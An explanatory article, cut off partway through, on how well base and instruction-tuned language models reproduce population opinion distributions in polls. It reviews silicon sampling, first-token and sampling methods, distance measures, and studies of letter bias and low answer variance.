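# Base and instruction-tuned language models as simulators of human opinion

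## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a population's opinions?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is and choosing one. Since the early 2020s, social scientists and computer scientists have used these models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Researchers describe a person in the prompt (the model's input text), add a poll question, and count the reply as that person's answer. By collecting thousands of replies, they can produce something like a poll without interviewing the public. Proposed uses include piloting questionnaires, testing policies and doing market research.

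A poll question has no correct answer, so a simulation is accurate if it reproduces the population's opinion distribution, which is the share of people who choose each option. If 40 percent of a country strongly supports a law and 10 percent strongly opposes it, a good simulation should give those answers about 40 and 10 percent of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer represents the country's opinions badly, even if each reply sounds like something a citizen might say.

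How well a model simulates a population's opinions may depend on how its developer trained it. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. A tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The chatbots most people have used are tuned models. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emulate or Estimate?* that several teams that simulate opinion have chosen base models, citing skewed opinions in tuned ones. They add that the studies with disappointing results mostly tested tuned models.

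### What a base model learns

Formally, a language model is a conditional probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens so far. Developers train a base model on existing text by adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of a recent open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

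The penalty pushes the network towards the spread of what people wrote, which matters for opinion research, and it heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a sentence appears many times in the training text, with four different continuations in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If the network gives exactly those probabilities, its average penalty is 1.28 (in natural logarithms). If it gives each continuation 25 percent, the penalty is 1.39. If it gives the most common continuation 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent, the penalty rises to 2.78. The spread of what people wrote may still differ from the spread of opinion in a population, because the people who write on the internet are not a random sample of voters.

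The same pressure favors a network whose internal state carries some record of what sort of person wrote the text so far, because that record improves prediction. For example, the likely continuations of "The government should" are different after a paragraph praising trade unions than after a complaint about taxes.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe a different set, and O-authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and no byline. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, and then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31 percent were consistent with an A-author, 33 percent with a B-author, and the other 36 percent only with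 an O-author, close to the even split in the training data. A linear classifier identified the author type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time.

The network as a whole has no consistent view of the toy world, because one generated article contradicts the next. Andreas concludes that when the authors of the training text disagree, there is no reason to expect a belief that belongs to the model as a whole; beliefs belong to whichever author the context suggests. (A theory from online forums, which treats a language model as a simulator of many possible characters, starts from much the same thought.)

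Real text is messier, and Andreas is clear that real models do not identify authors so cleanly. But he reviews a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. They found a single unit in it whose activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy. This is decent evidence that a network can learn something about a writer's attitude from prediction alone. But a network can detect that a reviewer is annoyed without representing proportions accurately, such as the share of retired teachers who oppose a given tax.

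### What tuning changes

A base model continues text, so it does not always answer a question when given one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant, and most later methods are variations on this one.

The developers hired 40 contractors. For supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such replies. For preference tuning, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the assistant so that its outputs earned higher scores from the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning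 from human feedback (RLHF).

Training on example answers keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper that sets out a current recipe, describes this stage as ordinary next-token prediction on pairs of prompt and response. Preference tuning changes the objective, and this difference matters for simulation because the reward depends on how much the raters like an answer, not on how many people in the population would give it. An opinion that a tenth of the public holds might earn the highest score or the lowest.

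Newer training methods differ in the details. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. Many developers also add a round of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule checks the output, for instance whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method instils mostly the preferences of the contractors and the researchers themselves, not human values in some broader sense. The method worked extremely well by its own standard, since the contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

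The distinction between base and tuned models has become less clear since 2022. After the main pretraining of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained it on another 100 billion tokens that deliberately include instruction data and worked-out reasoning, to prepare it for later tuning. They still call the result a base model. When a recent base model is compared with its tuned version, the base model may therefore already have had a little assistant-style training, and the tuned version a lot. In 2022, the base model had practically none and the tuned version had some.

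Simulated populations and generative agents (programs in which a language model plays characters that interact with users or one another) mostly run on tuned models today. This is because a tuned model will take on a persona from a plain instruction and because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note, developers do not release the base versions of their frontier models.

### Silicon sampling

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), by political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, is the best-known demonstration that a language model can stand in for a population. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) puts its citations at more than 1,300. The study used Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, which *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) lists among the base models.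 The result that launched the field is therefore about a base model, and people can easily forget this when they cite the study in support of simulations that run on chatbots.

Argyle and colleagues started from the problem that training text is skewed. If V is a person's vote and B is the person's background, the overall vote share is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backgrounds. A model used alone supplies both factors, and its P(B) reflects who writes online. In silicon sampling, the researcher instead takes the backgrounds from a nationally representative survey and uses the model only for P(V | B), the probability of a vote given the background.

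Suppose that 70 percent of the writers in the training text live in cities, and that 80 percent of these urban writers back a certain party, compared with 20 percent of the rural writers. Without any description of the respondent, the model would give the party 62 percent. If the real population is split evenly between city and country, the survey's weights correct the figure to 50 percent. The survey cannot correct an error in the conditional distribution P(V | B), and Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only to the extent that the model gets this distribution right.

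Argyle and colleagues created one "silicon subject" for each human participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies (ANES) and in a study that had asked people to describe both parties' supporters. They used a template to turn each person's survey record into a short first-person backstory, with sentences like "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white." The categories were coarse. In the template for the party descriptions, anyone aged 18 to 24 became "young", anyone over 60 "very old", and anyone with an income below $15,000 "very poor". Such a backstory is an early form of persona prompt, the text that tells or shows a model whom to speak as.

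They ran three tests:

- **Word lists.** Human and silicon subjects each gave four words to describe Democrats and four for Republicans. The researchers then paid 2,873 people to judge the 7,675 resulting lists. These judges took 61.7 percent of the human lists to be the work of a human, and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. The lists were not identical in content, though. With the writers' characteristics held constant, judges found mentions of social groups more often in GPT-3's lists, by about 8 percentage points, and mentions of personality traits less often, by about 6.
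- **Votes.** Here the backstory ended with words such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers read off the probabilities of the next token, adding up variants such as "Trump", "trump" and "Donald". The simulated votes in *Out of One, Many* tracked the survey's in all three elections. They failed for pure independents, the people who lean towards neither party.
- **Associations.** Using the 2016 survey, the researchers had the model fill in one missing answer at a time in an interview-style transcript, and then checked whether pairs of answers went together as strongly as they do among humans. Their measure was Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). The average gap between silicon and human data was 0.026.

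The last figure is impressive, but the task was relatively easy because each silicon subject came with the real person's answers to all the other questions in the set, and someone's party, ideology and church attendance already reveal a good deal about how they vote. The failure on independents is consistent with this, as the model did well when the backstory contained strong political cues and badly when it contained few.

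Argyle and colleagues tested language models for what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in the model mirror those within a range of human subgroups. They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should not be able to tell the generated answers from human ones. They should be able to infer the respondent's background from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory given to the model in form, tone and content. The associations between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for these criteria, and they do not claim that a model can simulate a specific individual.

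The criteria mostly don't test for variety within a group. If every conservative silicon subject gave the same believable conservative answer, readers would still find it human and would still guess the writer's politics. The problem would show up only as associations that are too strong. To detect it directly, a researcher has to compare whole distributions of answers, which requires a way to get a distribution from the model.

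### Getting a distribution out of a model

One method uses **first-token probabilities**. The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options and reads the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Santurkar and colleagues did this for 1,498 questions from Pew opinion polls. They ignore all other continuations, set refusals aside, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If the four letters get 12, 5, 2 and 1 percent, the opinion distribution is 60/25/10/5, which doesn't show that 80 percent of the probability was on other tokens.

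The method takes little compute, since one pass through the model gives the whole distribution. But the probabilities are for the answer letters, and a model can favour a letter because of its position in the list, whatever the option means. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) summarises earlier findings that the probabilities are also usually much more concentrated than human opinion, with most of the weight on a few answers.

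**Pooling sampled answers** means running the model many times, with the same persona prompt or with many different ones, and counting the replies. The replies don't have to be option letters. Grief-Albert and colleagues give base models the beginning of an interview transcript, collect 100 free-text replies per question without showing the options, and have another language model assign each reply to an option. This removes the problem of letter positions but adds some noise. The judging model agreed with a human coder on 74 percent of a sample of 200 cases, and it could use only about 80 to 87 percent of the replies, depending on the base model.

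Sampling also involves a setting called temperature. At 1, the software draws tokens with the probabilities that the model computed. Lower values make likely tokens even more likely, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Argyle and colleagues used 0.7 for their word lists and associations. At that setting, a model whose probabilities matched a 40/30/20/10 split exactly would produce answers in the proportions 46/31/17/6.

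The researcher can also ask the model to state the distribution of answers directly, for example as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". The model then describes the population instead of answering as one of its members. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this estimation, and they call simulating one respondent at a time emulation.

The choice among these methods can matter more than the choice of model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this with a biased coin. They told the model the coin's probability of heads and had it simulate a flip. The first-token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated probability. The match was much better when the model wrote out a sequence of 30 flips in one reply or stated the percentages.

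On real survey questions, GPT-4's error on the researchers' measure was 0.550 using first-token probabilities, 0.278 using a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.229 using a stated distribution. With only 30 draws, even a perfect sampler would show an error of about 0.115. The test covered only tuned chat models, so it doesn't show how base models would perform. But because the error varied so much with the method, a claim about how well a model matches public opinion is incomplete without an account of how the researchers extracted the distribution.

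### Scoring the match

Meister and colleagues' benchmark uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Total variation distance does not depend on the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If every human answers "A great deal", a model that always chooses "A fair amount" gets the same worst possible score as one that always chooses "Not at all". They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the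 two distributions' running totals at every option but the last, counting from the first. With four options, it ranges from 0 to 3.

Normalized entropy measures how evenly the answers in a single distribution are spread across the options. It is −Σ p log p divided by the logarithm of the number of options, so it is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 1 when all options are equally common.

Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 on a question with four ordered options. The table compares four possible models with this split. The uniform baseline gives every option the same share, and researchers use it to represent complete ignorance about the question.

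| Distribution of answers (%) | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: 40/30/20/10 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always the first option: 100/0/0/0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always the second option: 0/100/0/0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Uniform baseline: 25/25/25/25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Human shares reversed: 10/20/30/40 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

For the model that always picks the first option, the differences are 60, 30, 20 and 10 points, and half their sum is 60 points, or 0.6. The human running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model's are 1, 1 and 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. The same steps give 0.2 and 0.5 for the uniform baseline. So this model, which always picks the most common human answer, does worse on both measures than a baseline with no information about human answers.

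The measures give conflicting results in the other rows. Always choosing the second option scores worse than always choosing the first by total variation distance but better by Wasserstein distance, because the second option is closer to the middle of opinion. The reversed distribution has exactly the same entropy as the human distribution even though it reverses the public's opinions, so a realistic spread does not prove that a simulation is accurate.

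The scale a paper uses also affects how accurate a simulation appears. Santurkar and colleagues calculate a score by dividing the Wasserstein distance by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. On this question, the uniform baseline would score 0.83. The model that always picks the first option would still score 0.67, even though it simulates a public with no disagreement.

The order in the table also holds for real questions. Averaged over the three sets of questions in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, the uniform baseline has a total variation distance of 0.363, while a distribution that puts all its probability on the true majority answer has 0.712. This order depends on opinion being divided, and two of the three sets consist of questions picked because groups or countries disagree on them. When 90 percent of people give the same answer, always choosing that answer gives a distance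 of only 0.1, compared with 0.65 for the uniform baseline.

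## Do base models match opinion polls better than tuned models?

In the first large comparison, base models matched opinion polls better than tuned models did. Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, automation, privacy and race. Pew recruits its panel of about 10,000 Americans by randomly sampling home addresses, and between about 2,500 and 10,000 people answered each poll. For each of the 1,498 questions, OpinionQA gives the share of people who chose each option, both for the public as a whole and for 60 overlapping groups, including Republicans, widowed people, Hindus and people with family incomes below $30,000.

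The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They classed four as base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci (the model used in *Out of One, Many*) and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The other five were tuned. All nine date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models match opinion polls.

Santurkar and colleagues gave each model only the question and its lettered options, with no persona prompt. They compared the model's first-token probabilities with the human answers using their Wasserstein-based score, on which 1 is a perfect match. If the last option was a hedge such as "Neither", they placed it in the middle of the scale. A model's representativeness score is its average over all questions.

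None of the nine models matched public opinion well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the national distribution of opinion than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. But OpenAI's large tuned models scored lower than the base model, davinci. The table gives scores by ideology and income for davinci, for text-davinci-003, the most recent OpenAI model tested, and for one pair of models from AI21.

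| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 | 0.805 | 0.778 | −0.027 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 | 0.800 | 0.780 | −0.020 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 | 0.810 | 0.804 | −0.006 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 | 0.786 | 0.788 | +0.002 |
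| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 | 0.780 | 0.782 | +0.002 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 | 0.825 | 0.813 | −0.012 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 | 0.794 | 0.790 | −0.004 |

The tuned model text-davinci-003 matched the opinions of all 60 groups worse than the base model davinci did. The match score fell least for atheists (by 0.046) and most for people who did not finish high school (by 0.117). Santurkar and colleagues report that OpenAI's tuned models moved towards people who are liberal, well educated and wealthy, but this is true only relative to other groups. Liberals, for example, became the best-matched ideological group because their score fell less than the others'.

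The gap between davinci and text-davinci-003 reflects both tuning and a change of base model. According to the paper's list of models, OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. AI21's models allow a cleaner comparison because j1-grande-v2-beta is a tuned version of j1-grande, and their scores barely differ. However, the researchers relied on the vendors' incomplete descriptions and suspected that j1-grande might already have had some instruction tuning.

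The study also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The paper describes text-davinci-001 as a model that OpenAI tuned on example answers. Its score with moderates was 0.716, much closer to text-davinci-003's 0.705 than to davinci's 0.792. The study therefore provides good evidence that OpenAI's tuned models of that period fitted the polls worse than davinci did, but much weaker evidence that RLHF was the cause.

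### Near-certain answers

On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. No large group of people is that unanimous about gun rights, even within one party. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was simply wrong about the public or was giving the most common opinion of some group within it.

To test whether models reproduce mainly a group's most common answer, the researchers sharpened each ideological group's distribution until nearly all its weight sat on that answer. They did this by applying a temperature of 0.001 to the human response shares instead of token probabilities. They then compared every model with both the real and the sharpened distributions on contentious topics. Only text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 percent.

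Comparing whole distributions of answers shows that text-davinci-003 reproduces none of the disagreement among Democrats. A researcher who compared only the model's top answer with the top answer among Democrats would miss this and conclude that the model represents them very well.

### Steering towards a group

These scores describe the models' default answers, which a persona prompt might improve. Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer each model towards the views of 22 groups on 500 questions on which those groups disagree. They used three kinds of prompt: an earlier survey question with the group's answer filled in, a short self-description, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group.

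Steering improved most models modestly, but the differences between well-matched and badly matched groups remained. After steering, the base model davinci scored 0.832 for Republicans and 0.840 for Democrats, against 0.748 and 0.767 for text-davinci-003, and it still scored higher for all 22 groups. AI21's pair again differed, with the tuned version scoring higher than its base for Democrats (0.848 against 0.840) but lower for Republicans (0.814 against 0.826).

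These figures probably overstate how well the models match the polls. For each question, the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts gave the best match with the group, a choice that requires already having the poll results.

Some of davinci's gain may also come from help with the answer format rather than from the description of the group. In a separate check on the same 500 questions, the researchers added an instruction and a dummy example of the answer format, without describing any respondent. Davinci's match with people aged 30 to 49 rose from 0.793 to 0.850. Its scores after steering towards men and women were not much higher, at 0.869 and 0.864. The groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a persona has little effect on a base model until the prompt makes the format of a multiple-choice question clear.

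### The bias towards option "A"

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) raises a much more serious objection to the method itself. The paper applies the same first-token method to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, but replaces the opinion polls with 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance, employment and income, and the human answers come from about 3.2 million people.

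Census questions are a useful test because the spread of the true answers varies widely from question to question. The numbers of men and women are almost equal, so answers to the question about sex have a normalized entropy close to 1. Most people answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months, so the entropy of those answers is low. A model that represents the population even roughly should give spread-out answers to the first question and concentrated answers to the second.

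The entropy of each base model's answers was about the same for every question and depended mostly on the model's size, with larger models giving more even answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced this to the models' preference for certain letters as option labels. They define A-bias as the gap between a model's average probability of answering "A" across different orders of the options and the probability if it had no letter preference, which is 1 divided by the number of options.

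If a model gives "A" 80 percent on every question with two options, its A-bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. When "A" stands for "male", the model seems to describe a population that is 80 percent male, but swapping the two options makes that population 80 percent female. All the models had substantial A-bias, and those with up to a few billion parameters chose "A" almost regardless of the question. Tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

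A small experiment suggests that the bias toward particular letters comes from how common they are in written English. "A" is a common first word in English sentences, and "I" is even more common. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the label "B" with "I", the small models switched their preference to "I". With labels that are about equally frequent, such as "R", "S" and "N", the letter preference weakened somewhat, but the models then leaned more on an option's position in the list.

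Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found similar sensitivity in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. On their measure of how far answers shift, changing the order of the options scored 24.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 45.8 for the 13-billion-parameter version, while adding a typo to the same questions scored 1.7 and 11.6. Option order also affects human respondents, and survey researchers treat it as a nuisance to correct for, but in these models it can outweigh the content of the question. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, later tested nine models with ten changes to the wording and answer options of World Values Survey questions.

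The standard correction for a model's preference for a letter or position is to ask each question with the options in every possible order and average the results. This cancels out that preference and leaves the model's preference for an answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues borrowed the method from human surveys and capped the number of orders at 5,000 for long lists and at 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query.

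After the correction, base models spread their answers almost evenly across the options. Their normalized entropy was about 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. For example, they gave nearly equal shares to having and not having recently given birth.

Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, so the content of the question did affect them. This generally didn't bring the answers closer to the census, and tuning clearly reduced the distance only in models above 70 billion parameters. Every model, base or tuned, was closer to the uniform baseline than to the US population. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but it was closer to the census than to the baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

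The census test therefore does not support the view that base models are better simulators than tuned models. The base models' apparent knowledge disappeared when the order of the options changed, and only large tuned models visibly improved.

### Why a know-nothing model seems to represent someone

When a model spreads its answers evenly across the options, its score with a group depends only on how evenly that group's own answers are spread. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and one group splits 30/25/25/20 while another splits 70/20/7/3. On Santurkar and colleagues' scale, the model scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.64 with the second. A researcher could easily misread this gap as evidence that the model represents the first group's views, perhaps because its members wrote more of the training text.

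Throughout their data, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it. The relationship was nearly linear. They repeated the analysis on the Pew questions with models other than OpenAI's, and all of these models were closer to the uniform baseline than to any demographic group.

This undercuts a finding of the original study, in which all the base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of internet writers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the best-matched groups are the income, ideology and religious groups whose answers to the Pew questions are closest to uniform. Every model matched people over 65 and widowed people badly, and their answers are the furthest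 from uniform among the age and marital-status groups.

In the original study, davinci scored between 0.75 and 0.80 across groups, and text-davinci-003 between 0.66 and 0.72. In the 40/30/20/10 example, the uniform baseline scores 0.83 and a model that always picks the first option scores 0.67. A wide gap in davinci's favour is therefore roughly what one would expect if davinci's answers contained almost no information about American opinion and text-davinci-003 picked a single option each time.

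Only 1.5 percent of people's answers in the Pew polls were refusals, but the four base models gave the "Refused" option between 13 and 21 percent. An even split across four ordinary options and "Refused" would give each 20 percent. The tuned model text-davinci-003 was close to the human rate, at 2.0 percent.

Santurkar and colleagues included a baseline that puts all its weight on one randomly chosen option for each question. A later test of matched base and tuned models included a very different baseline, a uniform distribution, which spreads its weight equally across the options.

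### What remains of the original result

Santurkar and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They repeated their analysis with the options of each question in one random order, the same for all models, and davinci still led text-davinci-003 by 0.804 to 0.682 overall. This rules out Pew's order of options as the cause of the gap. It doesn't resolve the main objection, because a model that spreads its answers evenly across the options would also keep its lead over a model that picks one option, whatever the order.

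If anything, the results of this check support the objectors. Scrambling the options raised davinci's score for every ideological group, including from 0.772 to 0.792 for the very conservative. A model that used the meaning of the options should not do better when their order is confusing. One explanation is that "A" usually stands for an extreme answer in Pew's order, such as "A great deal". After scrambling, a model that favours "A" will sometimes pick a middle option, which a Wasserstein-based score penalises less.

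When text-davinci-003 collapses onto one option, giving it more than 99 percent of the probability, the result does not depend on the choice of baseline because it is measured from the model's output alone.

This appears to conflict with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that tuned models' corrected answers were usually more evenly spread than the census. But the correction averages over many prompts that list the options in different orders. A model that puts 99 percent on "A" in every order will look perfectly even after averaging, although it was nearly certain on each prompt. The high entropy of its corrected answers comes from the order of the options and has nothing to do with differences among people.

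The evidence for a relative shift towards liberals is also stronger than Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow. They suggest that letter and position biases could cause the shift. Yet with scrambled options, text-davinci-003 scored 0.708 with liberals and 0.639 with the very conservative, while davinci scored 0.782 and 0.792. When each question has its own random order, a preference for "A" doesn't consistently select liberal answers, so it is hard to see how this bias alone could produce the shift.

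The claim that base models have learned the public's opinions remains unproven, but it hasn't been refuted, because the lettered multiple-choice format may have caused the failure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that only sufficiently large models seem able to handle multiple-choice questions, and they present their paper as a critique of a popular method. In *Out of One, Many*, Davinci did much better when it only had to continue a sentence about how someone voted.

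However, the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried eight other prompts with the openly available models and reached the same conclusions. One prompt named the American Community Survey, another asked the model to answer as a US household would, and a third copied the interview style of *Out of One, Many*.

They also had models fill in whole questionnaires from scratch, adding each answer to the prompt for the next question. They generated 100,000 completed census forms with each model (500 with GPT-4) and trained a classifier to tell these from real ones. The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time for every model. On the 2016 election survey from *Out of One, Many*, it was right at least 99 percent of the time, though this test did not include OpenAI's models.

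This result qualifies the early success of silicon sampling. A model can be good at predicting one missing entry in a real person's record and still be unable to generate a realistic respondent from scratch, which is what a researcher without survey data would need.

### Too little variety in other polls

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) is the best evidence that the near-certainty of text-davinci-003 is not peculiar to that model or to first-token probabilities. The study used a different model and did not use answer letters.

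One study gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the personas of 7,530 real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. Each prompt listed the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party and interest in politics. The model then rated 16 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). It replied 30 times per persona, producing about 3.6 million ratings.

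Every overall average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a loose standard because people's ratings vary a great deal. The groups also came out in nearly the right order from coldest to warmest. When Bisbee and colleagues separated the personas by party and race, ratings of the parties and of liberals and conservatives were often 10 to 20 points too extreme. The ratings also varied too little, most of all for racial and religious groups and within each party.

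Researchers have proposed using simulated respondents to plan surveys, but their low variance can lead planners to recruit too few people, because the number a survey needs depends on how much answers vary. Bisbee and colleagues imagined a study of whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. In the real data, the increase was 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the ChatGPT data, it was 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1. A researcher who trusted the simulation would conclude that 33 respondents were enough to detect the change with near certainty, but would need almost ten times as many based on the real data.

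The simulated data also distorted relationships between variables. Bisbee and colleagues regressed attitudes on age, income, party and other traits, once with the human data and once with the simulated data. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48 percent differed significantly from their human counterparts, and 32 percent of those had the opposite sign. Associations with ideology matched the human data best, and those with most other traits matched considerably worse.

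The results also changed over time. The same prompt gave noticeably less extreme ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model. Bisbee and colleagues mention further RLHF as one possible reason, but they couldn't check because OpenAI doesn't publish such changes.

The model wrote out its ratings as numbers, so this study shows that tuned models' narrow answers are not just an artifact of reading letter probabilities. It can't show that tuning caused the narrow answers, because the researchers had no base model for comparison. They repeated parts of the work with GPT-4 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, but these are also tuned models.

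Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, also report low variance on each topic and a strong bias whose direction changes at random from one topic to the next, a pattern they call machine bias. Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, compared millions of simulated answers with the European Social Survey. Because they thought it likely that simulated answers would vary little, they proposed a new similarity measure that accounts for this.

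If Boelaert and colleagues are right that the direction of the bias is random, the problem is harder to fix than a constant political lean. A researcher could in principle estimate a constant lean on old questions and subtract it from new ones, but a bias that changes with the topic has to be measured each time against the poll that the simulation was supposed to replace. The OpinionQA results also hint at variation across topics. The group that text-davinci-003 matched best overall was its best match on only 57.5 percent of individual topics, and on religion the model was closest to conservatives. Davinci was no more consistent, at 56.2 percent.

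Newer models still have these problems. In 2025, the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight compared simulated answers with a real poll. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models were off by between 4 and 23 percentage points on approval of Donald Trump and voting intentions for Congress. For the main demographic groups, the average error was about 8 points. Even the best model almost never gave the minority answer "don't know", which about 3 percent of people chose.

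Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but academic work points in a similar direction. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models of very different sizes against a large US election survey. They found that performance varied widely between models, was weak for subgroups, and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

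Morris, Leff and Enns report further experiments from Verasight in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly and publish the results, so a model could do well on that question by having read the polls, which makes it unclear what a good match demonstrates.

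## Is answering as a respondent a different task from predicting the poll?

A model whose training data included a poll might be able to reproduce the result (estimation) without being able to answer as each respondent would (emulation). Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that researchers have conflated these two abilities, and that this explains much of the disagreement about simulated opinion.

Suppose that 60 percent of Democrats favor a tax and 40 percent oppose it, and that a model has learned this exactly. To estimate the poll, it writes "60, 40", which gives a total variation distance of 0. To emulate the poll, it has to answer "favor" in 60 percent of its runs and "oppose" in the rest, so the randomness of its output has to match the disagreement among Democrats. If it always gives the likelier answer, the pooled result is 100/0 and the distance is 0.4, even though each reply was the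 best single guess about that respondent.

There is reason to expect tuning to affect the two tasks differently. Estimation has one best reply, so a model loses nothing by always giving it, whereas emulation fails if the model always gives the same reply. Detailed personas can restore some variety, because a model may answer differently as a banker than as a union member even if it never varies its answer for either one. But people with the same background also disagree, and to reproduce that disagreement the model has to vary its answers for the same persona.

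### Three matched pairs

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions: Qwen3-14B and the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They used 59 four-option questions from a September 2019 Pew poll on economic inequality. Each model answered under seven conditions. One gave no description of the respondent, and the others described a Democrat, a Republican, a very liberal person, a very conservative person, a Protestant or an upper-income person.

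For emulation, the models replied in free text without seeing the options, and a judge model sorted the replies. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The tuned models were instructed to give "the response that a person with the following attribute would give". The researchers raised the tuned models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

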